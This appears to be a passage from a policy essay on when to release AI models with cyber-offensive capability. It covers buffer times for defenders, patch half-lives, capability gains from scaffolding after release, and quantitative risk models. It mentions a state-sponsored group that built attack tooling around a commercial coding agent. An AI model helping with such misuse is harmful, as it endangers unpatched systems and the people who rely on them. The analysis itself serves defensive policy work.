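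A readiness rule therefore needs a latest date, which the estimate from the fourth step can supply. Once the most dangerous attackers have an equally useful model, keeping the restricted model from defenders no longer delays those attackers. It may still delay less skilled people who would misuse an easy public service, so the developer could give more defenders access while keeping its safeguards against misuse. If the date arrives before defenders are ready, the developer should say so openly and not treat the date as proof of readiness.

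Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some of them. Early access for defenders followed by public release was best in 31%, and immediate release of an open model with safeguards in 44%. These shares are not probabilities. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of combinations with the narrowest range of assumptions, and in 32% when Commey widened the range. Two equally capable models may therefore need different policies if attackers can replace one more easily than the other, and a threshold based only on ability would not account for that difference.

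### Can past times predict future ones?

There are few historical cases, and only six of the famous tools have a usable time to a safer default. If those six were a random sample, there would be a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that all of them were quicker than the true 90th percentile. A forecaster would need 29 random cases to be 95% sure of including at least one slower than that. The fame of these tools biases the sample towards slow cases, so the real chance is lower than 53%, but nobody knows by how much. For defaults, the record can show whether adaptation takes months or years, but little more.

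Patching data cover far more cases, so the method is more reliable when applied to them. But conditions change, as they did when browsers began to update themselves, so a policy should use recent data for the products in question and repeat the calculation as new data arrive. Older data are still useful for showing how much the times can change.

Historical intervals may also include time before defenders started working on a fix. Most of the delay in changing the Kerberos default, for example, seems to have come before Microsoft decided to act. If a threshold made companies start at once, they might need much less time than they took in the past.

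However, restricting a model may remove the pressure that makes defenders act. If early access prevents attacks for seven months, managers who respond only to attacks, as many OpenSSL users did in 2002, may do nothing during those months. Historical times that include a wave of attacks would then underestimate how long defenders need when there are no attacks. Governments could pair the threshold with funding or binding deadlines, so that defenders don't wait until someone is harmed to do the work.

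AI will probably speed up some steps of repair, which could make historical times obsolete, but the effect depends on which steps get faster. Suppose that writing a patch takes 60 days and that the number of exposed machines then halves every 100 days. It takes 392 days in total until only 10% are exposed. If AI cuts the writing to 10 days, the total falls to 342 days, a 13% reduction. If organisations also use AI to halve the number of exposed machines every 50 days, the total falls to 176 days, which would fit into a seven-month buffer but not a four-month one.

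Landolt and colleagues assume that AI does not affect patch installation. This is a sensible starting point while people still have to approve updates for important systems, but it would be wrong for a company that lets software test and install patches by itself. For such a company, the historical figure should apply only to the steps that still work as they did before, and the rest need new measurements.

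### When a model becomes more capable after release

The buffer may end early even if nobody trains or steals a better model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways users can get more out of an existing model: giving it more computing time per task, building better software around it, or combining it with something its developer did not have, such as secret information about vulnerabilities.

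Extra computing can make up for a smaller model. Researchers got Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by having it produce many answers and repeatedly combine them. In hacking, the software around a model can matter just as much. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a zero-day. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once someone publishes a design like this, others can easily copy it.

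If better software gives an open model the equivalent of two months of progress, a four-month buffer lasts only two months. With a half-life of 22 days, about 15% of machines are then still exposed when the buffer ends, instead of 2%. The open model could also cause the harm named in the first step without matching the restricted one in everything, as long as it is good enough to break into the hospitals' unpatched machines.

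Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time, and retest released models when new methods appear. They acknowledge the objection that the underlying model still limits what the software around it can achieve, and that many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. This makes a sudden leap by a weak model less likely. But a small improvement can push a model past the threshold if it was already close, and a developer can't withdraw an open model if a later test finds a problem.

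### Thresholds with numbers in them

Most developers' thresholds are too vague for a calculation like this. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the published ones and found undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few contained numbers. The AI company Magic would act if its model made it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. An early OpenAI framework proposed a limit based on doubling the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later dropped that limit, and Jackson and colleagues did not know why.

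Meta's threshold came closest to using adaptation times. It covered a model that could find and exploit critical flaws in popular, well-protected software "before defenders can find and patch them". The accompanying scenario specified flaws that human experts would need at least a month to find. That month measures how hard a flaw is to find and excludes the time needed to write and install a patch, so software with a 22-day half-life and software with a 900-day half-life would get the same threshold.

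*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common minimum for all developers. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could complete a whole simulated network attack, known as TLO, at a rate distinguishable from zero. Every developer would use the same test setup and a budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, so that results are easier to compare. The paper uses a model of expected harm to explain why the level matters, but the trigger depends only on ability, and the paper does not present it as a rule for deciding on release.

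The most detailed attempt to calculate the harm itself is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided cyber risk into nine scenarios, such as ransomware attacks on small companies, and estimated the expected loss in each from four factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

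They first estimated each factor without AI. For the ransomware scenario, nine security experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. Language models playing the role of experts made the estimates for all nine scenarios. In seven of them, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss.

The results are too uncertain to set a threshold in dollars. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. In two scenarios the estimated risk fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see which factor they disagree about.

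The simulated and human experts agreed much better on probabilities, with the simulated estimates on average within 6% of the human ones. This is mildly reassuring about Landolt and colleagues' success rates, which are also probabilities, although both kinds of experts could be wrong in the same way.

Such a model could use adaptation times to estimate an attack's chance of success. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, that an attempt on an unpatched machine succeeds 10% of the time, and that each success costs $200,000. If the share of machines that are unpatched halves every 100 days, 44% are still unpatched after four months, and the expected loss is $17.6 million a year. After seven months, 23% are unpatched, and the expected loss is $9.2 million a year. A regulator could compare the $8.4 million difference with the cost of three more months of restricted access.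 The saving would be smaller if attackers used a scanner to find unpatched machines, because their chance of success would then hardly fall as other owners installed the patch.
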